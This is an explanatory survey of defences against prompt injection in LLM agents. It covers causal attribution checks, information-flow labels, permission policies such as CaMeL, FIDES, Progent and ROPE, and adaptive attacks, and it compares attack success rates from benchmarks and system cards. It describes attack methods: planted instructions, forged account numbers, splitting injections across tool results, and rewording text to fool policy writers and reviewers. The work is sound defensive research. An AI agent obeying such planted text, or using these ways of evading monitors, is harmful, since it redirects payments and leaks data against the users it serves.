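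Auto mode's mistaken blocks come in clusters, because a classifier that doesn't know a server belongs to the company, for example, will block every attempt to send data there. If auto mode instead blocked 0.4% of harmless actions at random, 20 blocks would take 5,000 harmless actions on average, and 3 in a row would almost never happen. Three blocks in a row are therefore a sign that the classifier lacks information or that the agent keeps trying to do something forbidden.

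Returning to manual approval leaves the hardest cases to human reviewers, who did badly in Anthropic's study. They may do better here, because an approval prompt that follows several refusals is rare and obviously unusual, but the study didn't test this.

### Measuring what caused an action

Auto mode's classifier is designed to avoid outside text. Causal checks instead measure how much that text influenced the proposed action. If a stranger's email rather than the user's request led the agent to send a file, the check treats the action as suspicious.

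Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure influence by removing one part of the context at a time. The check runs only when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or running code. The influence of a part X on an action Y is

Δ_X(Y; C) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C ∖ X)

where C is the full context, C ∖ X is the context without X, and P is the probability that the model produces Y.

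Suppose an agent is about to send an email. The probability of that action is 0.8 with the full context, 0.4 without the user's request and 0.008 without a particular tool result. Using natural logarithms, the request has an influence of log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.7, and the tool result has an influence of log(0.8/0.008), or about 4.6. The tool result therefore influences the action much more than the user's request does.

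CausalArmor flags a tool result S if

Δ_S / |Y| > Δ_U / |Y| − τ

where U is the user's request, |Y| is the length of the action in tokens, and τ is a margin that the operator sets. The default is zero, which flags any tool result with more influence than the request. The length then cancels out and matters only for other margins. A higher τ flags more results.

Commercial models often don't provide the probabilities, so a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, estimates them. If CausalArmor flags a tool result, another model rewrites it to remove instructions and keep the facts. CausalArmor also replaces the agent's reasoning after that result with a placeholder before the agent chooses again. Without the placeholder, that reasoning sometimes led the agent to repeat the attack, and the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

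Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on 115 online shopping tasks from the DoomArena benchmark, in which the attacker reads the conversation and adapts the planted text to it. The agent ran on Gemini 3 Pro:

| Defence | Attack success | Utility without attack | Relative time without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.87% | 73.57% | 1.00 |
| Repeating the user's request | 72.70% | 65.04% | 1.06 |
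| PIGuard | 5.57% | 55.13% | 1.16 |
| CausalArmor | 3.65% | 70.96% | 1.38 |

CausalArmor was slower than PIGuard, a filter for planted instructions, but preserved much more of the agent's usefulness. Attacks that adapt to the conversation are a weaker test than attacks that adapt to the defence. Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker could spread an instruction across several tool results so that no single one has much influence, or practise on the small model that calculates the scores.

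They also prove a bound on the chance that an attack succeeds during a task:

P(success) ≤ T × M × e^−(β + γ)

T is the number of steps and M is the number of malicious actions available. β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action without outside text, and γ measures how strongly the cleaned text favours the right action over a malicious one. With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions and β + γ = 8, the bound is about 1.7%. But the proof assumes that the cleaning works, which an attacker would try to prevent.

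*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent again instead of using probabilities. It prepares several versions of the tool results that keep the facts but weaken anything that could direct the agent. It keeps the earlier steps fixed, so that any change in the agent's behaviour comes from the altered text. It then checks whether the agent still proposes the same tool call, allowing for small differences in wording. A call that disappears or changes substantially probably depended on an outside instruction.

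AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack in He and colleagues' tests, but it reduced utility by about 3% and doubled token use. The team then gave attackers full knowledge of the defence and many attempts, using a search method based on Nasr and colleagues'. These attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5–82.0% against other defences that had done well on fixed attacks. This is better evidence than the fixed tests, although it comes from the defence's own designers.

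An instruction that an agent reads early in a task may not affect its actions until much later. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore reruns the agent whenever a tool returns something and tracks the instruction's influence over several steps. None of the AgentDojo attacks in the main tests succeeded. The method raised false alarms on 2.06–5.15% of harmless tasks, or 2 to 5 of AgentDojo's 97.

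### Actions that should depend on an email

Suppose a supplier's email proposes a delivery slot on Thursday at ten, and the web shop's manager asks the agent to book the slot proposed in the email. The agent would be very unlikely to choose that slot without the email, but it might still book it without the manager's request, because the supplier asked for a confirmation. The email therefore has more influence on the booking than the request does, and CausalArmor's default setting would flag the email even though the manager authorised the booking.

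If the email instead contained an instruction to send the supplier a customer list, the email would again have the greater influence. The influence score doesn't measure the important difference, which is that the manager asked for the booking and not for the customer list.

Ahad and colleagues tested this problem with 24 matched cases. Each case had two versions of the same authorised action, with one necessary detail coming from the user in one version and from a legitimate tool in the other. Moving the detail to the tool made the action score as more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both of the models used to calculate scores. Making the action unauthorised also worsened the score, so the score does detect attacks, but moving the legitimate detail had a larger effect on average. A threshold that avoided every false alarm missed most of the unauthorised actions.

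This experiment used a reconstruction of CausalArmor's score, because the code wasn't available. Ahad and colleagues also ran the AttriGuard system itself 240 times on each kind of action. AttriGuard lets an action through if it survives the rerun and otherwise sends it to a second review:

| | Authorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Survived the rerun | 29.2% | 57.5% |
| Went to second review | 70.8% | 42.5% |
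| Blocked overall | 47.1% | 36.3% |

The second review blocked about 85% of the unauthorised actions it received and 67% of the authorised ones, but more than half of the unauthorised actions never reached it. Overall, AttriGuard blocked authorised actions more often than unauthorised ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

Much of the apparent conflict between these results and AttriGuard's 3% loss of utility on ordinary benchmarks comes from the choice of test cases. Ahad and colleagues built theirs around details that can come from a tool, and supplied the unauthorised actions themselves instead of having an attack produce them. Their percentages therefore don't predict how often AttriGuard would err in everyday use, but they do suggest that causal checks will look better than they are on benchmarks where users supply most of the details. Across 29 privileged decisions from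 harmless benchmark tasks, the user's request had the greater influence in 75% of those where the user had supplied the necessary detail, but in only 16.7% of those where the agent had to look it up.

He and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They exclude tasks in which the user lets outside text fully determine an action, such as "complete the to-do list in this file", because an attacker who can edit the file can add an item. They do try to cover partial delegation. If the user asks the agent to write to either Alice or Bob depending on a web page's language, the page may determine which of the two the agent writes to, but it may not add Carol as a recipient.

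### When the reviewer gives no answer

A reviewer can time out, lose its connection or return something unreadable. The software around it must then either allow the action (failing open) or block it (failing closed). *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can also overload reviewers. Failing open would then let unsafe actions through, while failing closed would stop the agent from doing legitimate work.

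Claude Code mostly fails closed. If the server gives no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. According to Anthropic's error guide, it stops the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. If the conversation is too long for Claude Code's own classifier and can't be shortened automatically, Claude Code shows an interactive user an ordinary approval prompt, and in an unattended run it doesn't take the action. Claude Code can also block a command if another program changes it after the review, because the verdict no longer applies to what would run.

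The agent must be able to distinguish a reviewer's refusal from a failure to assess the action. If the web shop's agent treats a timeout as a refusal, it may abandon the right repair and try a worse one. OpenAI's Codex therefore reports timeouts separately from refusals, with a message to the agent that a timeout alone doesn't mean the action is unsafe.

Failing closed can also leave a task in a dangerous state. If the web shop's agent pauses payments before a rollback and the reviewer then stops responding, the agent can neither finish the repair nor turn payments back on. An operator can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which recovery steps are safe to run without a reviewer, and by having the system alert someone when the agent stops halfway.

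## Permissions and data-flow rules enforced outside the model

Claude Code's auto mode and OpenAI's reviewer for Codex use a second model to judge whether an action is acceptable, but that model can also be wrong. External enforcement instead uses ordinary code to control which tool calls can run, because an attacker may already have fooled the agent.

One reason to enforce rules outside the model is that even a well-trained model tends to fail eventually if the attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A rule in code returns the same result for the same call every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating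 a blocked call.

### Least privilege, reference monitors and Biba's rules

The main ideas date from the 1970s. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. If the web shop's manager asks the agent to summarise yesterday's orders, the agent needs permission to read the orders but not to issue refunds.

A reference monitor checks every access against a policy. It must be impossible to bypass, impossible for an attacker to alter, and small enough for people to verify. In an agent, it naturally sits between the model and the tools. The Codex sandbox could be bypassed because it covered only one tool. A language model acting as the monitor would be too large for people to verify.

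K. J. Biba's 1977 integrity model ranks programs and data by how far a system can trust them. A program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's level, and no program can change anything above its own level. David C's rule for lowering an agent's privileges is similar, but applying it to the whole agent would stop the web shop's repairs, so newer systems try to apply it to individual pieces of data.

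### Labels on data

In the simplest version, each piece of data x has an integrity label I(x), which is 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted. A result is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input:

I(result) = min( I(x₁), …, I(xₙ) )

A call to a sensitive tool f can run only if

min( I(a₁), …, I(aₖ), I(d) ) ≥ I_min(f)

where a₁ to aₖ are the call's arguments, d is the information that led the agent to make the call, and I_min(f) is the level the tool requires. The label on d matters because an attacker can influence whether a payment happens without supplying the amount or the account.

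When a model produces a result, everything in its prompt counts as an input, because nobody can reliably determine which parts of the prompt influenced the output. A summary of an untrusted email is therefore also untrusted. One untrusted line in an agent's context likewise makes all its later decisions untrusted, so much of the design work goes into keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans.

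A second label can prevent leaks. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label each document with the people allowed to read it. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dave another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both, so the agent can email that text only to them.

### Paying an invoice

Suppose the web shop's manager asks the agent to pay the invoice in acme.pdf, a file that arrived by email. Some defences have a model write the whole plan before anything opens the file:

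1. Read acme.pdf.
2. Extract the amount and the account number.
3. Send that amount to that account.

Ordinary code then runs the plan, and the planning model never reads the file. If an attacker has added an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, the code won't follow it, because the plan has no step that sends email. If the attacker has changed the account number instead, step 3 sends the payment to the attacker. Girrens and Wang use a similar invoice to explain why setting the plan in advance doesn't stop an attacker from changing the data that flows through it.

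A label rule stops this payment. The file is untrusted, so the account number is too, and the payment tool requires a trusted one. But the genuine number arrives in the same file:

| Contents of the file | Agent that plans as it reads | Plan fixed in advance | Fixed plan with a label rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine invoice | Pays the supplier | Pays the supplier | Blocks the payment |
| Genuine invoice with a planted instruction | May obey the instruction | Pays the supplier | Blocks the payment |
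| False account number | Pays the attacker | Pays the attacker | Blocks the payment |

(In the second row, the planted text might still get the model that extracts the number to return a wrong one.)

To pay Acme, the agent must get the number from a source that outsiders can't edit. The manager could type it in, or the agent could look it up in the shop's own supplier register and take only the amount from the file. The payment tool would then need a separate rule for each argument, perhaps with a limit on the amount.

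### CaMeL

CaMeL writes its plan as a program. Girrens and Wang describe how it divides the work between two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary code that runs the program:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes the program. It never sees what the tools return.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When a step requires understanding free text, such as finding the account number in an invoice, the interpreter gives the text to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools.
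3. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, called a capability, showing where the value came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the capabilities of the arguments against that tool's policy.

The policy for the payment tool could require the account number to come from the user or the supplier register. Without such a policy, CaMeL would carry out the plan and pay the false account. Its guarantees therefore depend on somebody writing a correct policy for each tool.

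### FIDES

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, wanted an agent that could still choose its next step after seeing a result. Their system, FIDES, lets the planning model work in the usual loop but hides untrusted text from it:

1. When a tool returns a result, code labels each field.
2. If a field is less trustworthy than what the planner has read so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
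3. The planner can use that name as an argument in a later call, and FIDES fills in the content.
4. If the planner needs a summary or a detail from the text, a quarantined model produces it, and FIDES puts the answer in another untrusted variable.
5. The planner can also open a variable. The text then enters its context, and its later decisions count as untrusted.
6. Before each call, code checks the labels against the tool's policy. If it blocks the call, it informs the planner, which can try something else.

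The system can also limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. One bit can hardly contain a planted instruction, so a policy could let the planner make sensitive calls after reading it. An attacker who controls the text the quarantined model reads can still choose the answer, though. Costa and colleagues left this option out of their AgentDojo tests.

The policies in those tests also checked only whether untrusted text had influenced the decision to make a call, not the call's arguments. A planner that passed acme.pdf's account number to the payment tool without opening the variable would have satisfied such a policy, even if the number was false. FIDES can enforce stricter policies, such as requiring a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in the body, but its test results are weak evidence of whether it would block a false account number.

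### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use permissions without data labels. The permissions change with the task:

1. A model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes a policy, such as "allow read_file only for acme.pdf". It has seen no outside text at this stage.
2. Ordinary code checks every tool call and blocks any that no rule allows. The agent receives an explanation and can try another way.
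3. After a tool returns a result, a model may propose a new policy, because the agent may have learned that it needs another tool.
4. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, compares the two policies.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval from a person or a preset rule. A planted instruction may fool the model that writes the update, but it can't add a permission without this approval. Operators can also write permanent rules that override the model's.

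In the invoice example, the first policy can't name the right account because the model hasn't seen it. If the policy allows payments to any account, the agent can pay the false one. If it allows no payments yet, the agent has to request permission to pay the number in the file, and the approver needs to know Acme's real number to notice the fraud.

Narisetty and colleagues describe two other related systems. RTBAS checks labels before tool calls but uses a model for part of the screening. FORGE is a reference monitor that enforces policies written in Datalog, a logic language, and requires no changes to the agent.

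### Results on AgentDojo

All the published AgentDojo results for these systems show few or no successful attacks:

| System | Agent's model | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Tasks completed without attacks, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | o3 | None with it | 84% and 77% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 152 and 0 | 84% and 50% |
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% and 1.0% | Little change |

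The CaMeL figures come from Narisetty and colleagues' summary, which describes CaMeL's 77% as a result under attack. CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens. The FIDES percentages are averages over AgentDojo's four settings. The rows don't show which system is best, because the teams used different models, attacks and policies.

Costa and colleagues also tested a simpler agent that put everything it read into one context and labelled the context as a whole. Like FIDES, it stopped every attack, but it usually completed fewer tasks:

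| Setting | No policy checks | One label for the whole context | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables helped except in the travel tasks, where the policies allowed many tools even after the agent had read untrusted text. GPT-4o sometimes confused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. FIDES deliberately blocked many of the banking tasks that failed, because they required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, much like paying an invoice.

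Hiding text from the agent can also make it guess. In one task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It saw the amounts but not the descriptions, decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success.

The tests favoured the defences in some ways. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, and an operator wouldn't have that list. Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks that promoted a particular hotel, because choosing a bad hotel can require no extra permission. But they also made the test harder for Progent by automatically approving every expansion of its policy, as a careless user might. With a person reviewing the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, so the reviewer would have few to read.

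With only a fixed plan, Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, let 4 of 949 attacks succeed. Adding labels stopped those four but caused the large drop in utility already described. Labels added little protection on AgentDojo because the benchmark's attacker goals are instructions, which a fixed plan mostly stops anyway. Strict labels made a much larger difference in Choi and colleagues' tests of forged metadata, where the attacker supplied false values.

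### Adaptive attacks on Progent

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the Progent test in June 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They used the first eight user tasks in three of AgentDojo's settings and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack tried to get the policy writer to permit the harmful action by presenting it as a necessary step that the user had already authorised.

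| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

This result agrees with Shi and colleagues' adaptive tests on GPT-4o, but it adds only a little evidence. The team wrote a single attack template by hand. Its softer wording probably made the agent less likely to obey, which would explain why the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. The workspace tasks also lower every average, since the small model ignored the planted instructions there even without a defence. Nobody tried an attack that used only calls the policy already allowed. The team also builds security tools based on this type of defence.

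With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack in these tests fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the system made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger attack. A language model writes a planted text, learns how many different user requests the text hijacked, works out what kind of defence is probably active and writes a new text. The attacker knows neither the defence nor the user's request. On GPT-4o-mini, five defences had nearly stopped the fixed attacks, but AutoDojo restored some success against all of them except Progent. The success rate against the PIGuard filter rose from zero to 28%.

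Progent did worse on harder tasks. A group with some of the same members ran AutoDojo on AgentDyn, the benchmark of tasks that require replanning. Attacks on Progent succeeded more than 12% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B.

### Vague requests

A policy derived from a request can only be as precise as the request. Ma and colleagues sort requests into three levels, which in the web shop might look like this:

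| Level | Example | What the request fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | "Pay £400 to this account number" | The action and its arguments |
| Parameters open | "Pay the invoice in acme.pdf" | The action only |
| Action open | "Do what Acme's email asks" | Neither |

Attacks succeeded much more often when the user's request didn't specify what action to take. The policy writer then has no specific action to allow, and an attacker's instruction in an email can look like part of the request.

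Users could write more precise requests, but Ma and colleagues point out that people usually delegate these details. Asking the user to confirm the missing detail preserves the rule but brings back the problem of approval fatigue.

### ROPE's rules for each argument

Some outside sources deserve more trust than others. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, use this to let some delegated tasks go ahead. Before the agent starts, a model reads only the user's request and other trusted information, and chooses a rule for each sensitive argument. The main rules are:

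| Rule | Where the value may come from |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's request or verified identity |
| Sourced | The request, or an authenticated source the user named |
| Record | The request, or the user's own protected records |
| Constant | One value fixed in advance |

As the agent works, code records the source of each piece of text, using evidence such as a verified sender address. Before a sensitive call, the code checks that the value being passed appears in an accepted source. It matches whole values, so a trusted text containing "notevil.com" doesn't permit "evil.com". No model takes part in this check, and rewording an attack can't change the decision about a given value.

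Suppose a user asks the agent to download a document that Lily shared by email and send her a summary. ROPE accepts the link and Lily's address from her authenticated email, but not from a stranger's message signed "Lily". DRIFT checks calls against a plan made from the request. In the team's test, it guessed Lily's address before the agent had read her email, and then blocked the real one.

On AgentDyn, with GPT-4o-mini and no attack, ROPE completed many more tasks than the other strict defences:

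| Defence | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| ROPE | 36.7% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% |
| PFI, which hides untrusted content from the planner | 15.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% |

The standard attack succeeded 49.6% of the time without a defence and 0.3% with ROPE. AutoDojo's adaptive attacks hardly changed the result for ROPE, but on Qwen3-235B they raised the success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5%. DRIFT uses a model to judge changes to the plan, so reworded text can influence that judgement.

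ROPE still blocks payment of an invoice whose account number appears only in the invoice. In one test, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and ROPE blocked payment to the genuine account because its number appeared nowhere else. It would have blocked a false account for the same reason. If the shop has paid a supplier before, the record rule could accept the account number from the shop's past transactions.

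The results also depend on which model writes the rules. Those above are for Claude Opus 4.8, which loosened two default rules across the 60 tasks. Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67, and the attack success rate rose to 5.8%. Preventing the model from loosening any default reduced the rate to zero with every model tested, but the three cheaper models then completed only 15–18% of tasks.

### Repairs that nobody can plan in advance

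No plan or policy written at the start can specify the right repair for the web shop's checkout, because the agent first has to read logs that contain text written by strangers.

Li and colleagues found that defences that rely heavily on an initial plan, including CaMeL and DRIFT, lost much of their usefulness on AgentDyn for this reason. Progent had difficulty because its policy writer was less accurate with more tools, and an AgentDyn task offers about 33 on average, compared with 20 in AgentDojo. FIDES allows replanning, but if the planner opens the logs to diagnose the fault, its later repairs count as untrusted.

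The restricted answers in FIDES suggest a compromise in which a quarantined model reads the logs and chooses from a short list of actions, such as rolling back the last release, restarting the checkout or calling an engineer. The planner would see only the choice. An attacker could still cause the wrong choice, but could not add an action such as downgrading the database to a vulnerable version. The operator would have to list only actions whose harm would be tolerable at the wrong moment, and a person would still have to handle unusual faults. Costa and colleagues describe the mechanism for email tasks, and nobody has tested it on poisoned logs.

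### Agents that keep results between requests

Suppose the manager asks the agent on Monday to fetch Acme's invoice and on Tuesday to pay "the invoice from yesterday". If the agent stored the account number as an ordinary note, it would lose the number's connection to an untrusted file. SPA separately stores the value, its labels, and a description such as "account number from Acme's invoice".

On Tuesday, the planner reads only the description and writes a complete plan, including any branches and loops. Code checks the labels along every path before running anything. The account number the plan retrieves still has its label from Monday, so the check rejects the payment. Anything inside a branch also inherits the label of the condition, so an untrusted email can't determine whether a trusted payment happens.

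To test this, Girrens and Wang turned AgentDojo's tasks into conversations of two to five requests. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with labels on and 0.3% with labels off. When there was no attack, the agent completed 35.3% of tasks with labels on and 62.5% with labels off. It retrieved the right earlier result in about 90% of cases where one existed. Storage therefore worked well, and most of the loss in task completion came from the label checks, as it did for single requests.

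The security results are less informative. Only 0.6% of attacks succeeded even when labels were off and the planner could read the stored values. The attack was not designed to wait for a later request, so the test could not measure how much SPA's separation of values from descriptions helps against attacks that do wait.

SPA also applies the same requirement to every argument of a tool, so taking Acme's account number from the supplier register wouldn't be enough if the amount still came from the untrusted invoice. Girrens and Wang suggest setting separate requirements for each argument, or allowing a value's label to be raised after an explicit check. Without one of these, an agent that remembers more will accumulate more data that it can't act on.

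### Who writes the rules

An agent's proper permissions depend on the latest request, so they may have to change during a conversation. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on an issue in a software project and then to summarise the same issue. The first task needs permission to write in one comment box, and the second needs only permission to read. Clearing the agent's context would be the safest way to change permissions, but the agent would lose useful information. If the agent keeps the context, untrusted text in it may influence the new policy.

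Rules also need to be written in terms of actions whose meaning is clear. A rule that allows a click at a given position doesn't specify whether the click buys something. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which checks the web requests that result from an agent's clicks. A request to submit an order has a clearer meaning than a click, although the website's developers must help define that meaning.

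Using a model to write the rules saves labour but adds a source of error. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, that people make mistakes when writing them, and that hostile tool results may cause an update to relax them. The solver detects when an update expands permissions but can't judge whether the expansion is legitimate, so an attack can still succeed if a bad policy allows it, even when the policy is enforced perfectly.

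ROPE reduces the work by preparing a table of sensitive arguments and default rules once for each set of tools. A model drafts the table and people review it. Any argument they overlook stays unprotected. Labels have a similar weakness. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

### Harm within the rules

A permitted call can still carry harmful content. Ma and colleagues examined all 51 cases in their tests where the standard attack succeeded against ROPE. In 23, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply, without making a harmful tool call. In 21, the agent sent harmful content through a channel the user had approved, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague. In the other 7, the user had delegated a sensitive value to a source the attacker could write to.

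Data can also leak without appearing in the arguments of any call. If a program visits a certain website only when a private document mentions a merger, the site's owner can learn about the merger from the visit. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind, one of which uses errors that the attacker triggers. Costa and colleagues' formal guarantee for FIDES covers direct flows of data but excludes what an observer can infer from the sequence of calls. They consider blocking those inferences too restrictive, because it would mean forbidding most outside calls once an agent had read anything private.

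### Products and prototypes

Products such as Claude Code and Chrome already use simple permission rules. These rules apply to actions and sites, but they don't track each value from its source to the tool argument where it is used.

The evidence for the more elaborate designs comes from benchmarks. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to the agent-building toolkits LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK and to the coding agent OpenHands, and attack success fell to around 1% in each. This shows that developers can add Progent to existing agents with little work, but the tests used AgentDojo's simulated tools, and the paper reports no vendor that ships Progent. CaMeL is harder to adopt because developers must rewrite the agent. SPA and ROPE are research prototypes with published code. Narisetty and colleagues mention a deployed form of FIDES but name no product and give no results from its use.

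ROPE would also need mail services, banks and other platforms to give the agent's software verified information about the source of each value. Many already hold that information, but Ma and colleagues describe the coverage as uneven.

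## What published attack success rates show

Most tests of data-flow rules used research prototypes and simulated tools. For agents that people already use, the main public evidence is in system cards, which AI companies publish about new models. In one card from September 2026, the attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 was 0% in one test and 91% in another. Much of that gap came from differences in how the tests were designed.

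### One model, many rates

Companies usually test an agent on a set of scenarios. Each is a simulated task in which the attacker gets several attempts at a harmful goal, such as stealing private data. In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did:

| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts at each | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios with a success, safeguards on |
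|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 7.03% | 57.5% | 2.09% | 37.5% |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 7.14% | 50.0% | 5.11% | 57.1% |
| Browser | 129 | 10 | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.5% | 3.9% |

In the computer-use tests, the agent controls a desktop through its graphical interface.

The share of attempts that succeed matters most when an attacker has one chance at each target. If someone sends the same malicious email to 1,000 people and each person's agent follows its instructions 0.5% of the time, about five agents will follow them. The share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds matters more when an attacker can keep trying against one target.

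The added safeguards are mainly probes, which read the model's internal activations. They helped a great deal in the browser but not much in computer use. The apparent rise in computer use from 50.0% to 57.1% comes from a single scenario, in which the attacker failed in all 200 attempts without safeguards and succeeded once with them.

All these figures are for Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning on. With reasoning off and no safeguards, the share of attempts that succeeded rose to 17.44% in coding but fell to 17.8% in the browser. A rate measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to another, even for the same model.

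Attack success rates also depend on which model the attacker practised on. The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. The standard version found no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models in coding, so Gray Swan trained a stronger one against older Claude models. For the browser test, professional attackers developed their texts against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on Opus 4.8. Both attackers were adaptive in a sense, but Nasr and colleagues' search attack was a harder test because it revised its texts against the defence it was trying to beat.

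Anthropic also held a one-week contest in which people attacked Opus 4.8 and other models directly, without knowing which model was which. Opus 4.8 ranked between Opus 4.7 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6, as it had in most of the other tests.

Changes in the attacks make it hard to compare one system card with the next. Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 8.0% in Anthropic's earlier browser test, and Opus 4.8 had a rate of 31.5% in the newer one. This doesn't mean that Opus 4.8 was worse, because its rate on the earlier test was almost zero. Anthropic commissioned the new attacks because the old ones no longer worked.

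### The effect of repeated tries

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for one, ten and a hundred attempts. Narisetty and colleagues describe these figures as results for coding, but Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 lists the Gray Swan benchmark as a test of tool use.

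| Attempts | Predicted from the first rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The prediction is close for ten attempts and far too high for a hundred. One likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is then 4.7%, as reported. After ten attempts, the formula gives 54% in the vulnerable scenarios, or 34% overall. After a hundred, the attacker has succeeded in nearly all the vulnerable scenarios, or 63% overall.

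This simple mixture fits all three figures well, but other mixtures would too, so the fit doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios were safe. Putting an average rate into the formula gives too high an answer whenever the rate varies between scenarios.

Attempts at the same scenario are also related, because a trick that fails in one wording will probably fail in a similar one. Ten variations may therefore amount to only two or three independent attempts. This would also make the reported rates lower than the formula predicts, and the published totals don't show how much each cause contributed.

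The formula gives a rough estimate of how much repeated attempts raise the success rate, not an upper limit, because an attacker who learns from each failure could do better.

The same effect appears in Anthropic's coding tests, where 7.03% of attempts succeeded and the attacker broke 23 of 40 scenarios. If attempts were independent, 200 per scenario at that rate would have broken practically all 40. An average can also hide a single weak scenario. In the July 2026 computer-use test, 0.54% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800, and all of them were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%.

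### Gray Swan's benchmarks

The Opus 4.5 figures come from a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming. Gray Swan collected attacks from a public arena where thousands of people try to break models, then kept those that worked on several models. By May 2026, an attacker with a hundred attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with reasoning on in 9.6% of cases. Anthropic stopped reporting the benchmark because its models now resisted nearly all the attacks.

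Its replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, covers coding and computer use as well as other tools. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI companies. The version in Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5 has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The version in Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 tries:

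| Model | July version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – |

In September, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate of any model outside Anthropic, and most of the other companies' models had rates between 24% and 53%. In July, a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which was higher than the success rate against Opus 5 after fifteen attempts.

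The attack success rate for Opus 5 more than doubled between July and September, although Anthropic presented the model as unchanged. Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks, and Anthropic had begun to require outside testers to leave on its blocking classifiers, which screen for misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When one of these classifiers flags a request, an older model can answer instead. The new scenarios and attacks are the more likely cause, because Anthropic found that falling back to the older model didn't make attacks on this benchmark more successful.

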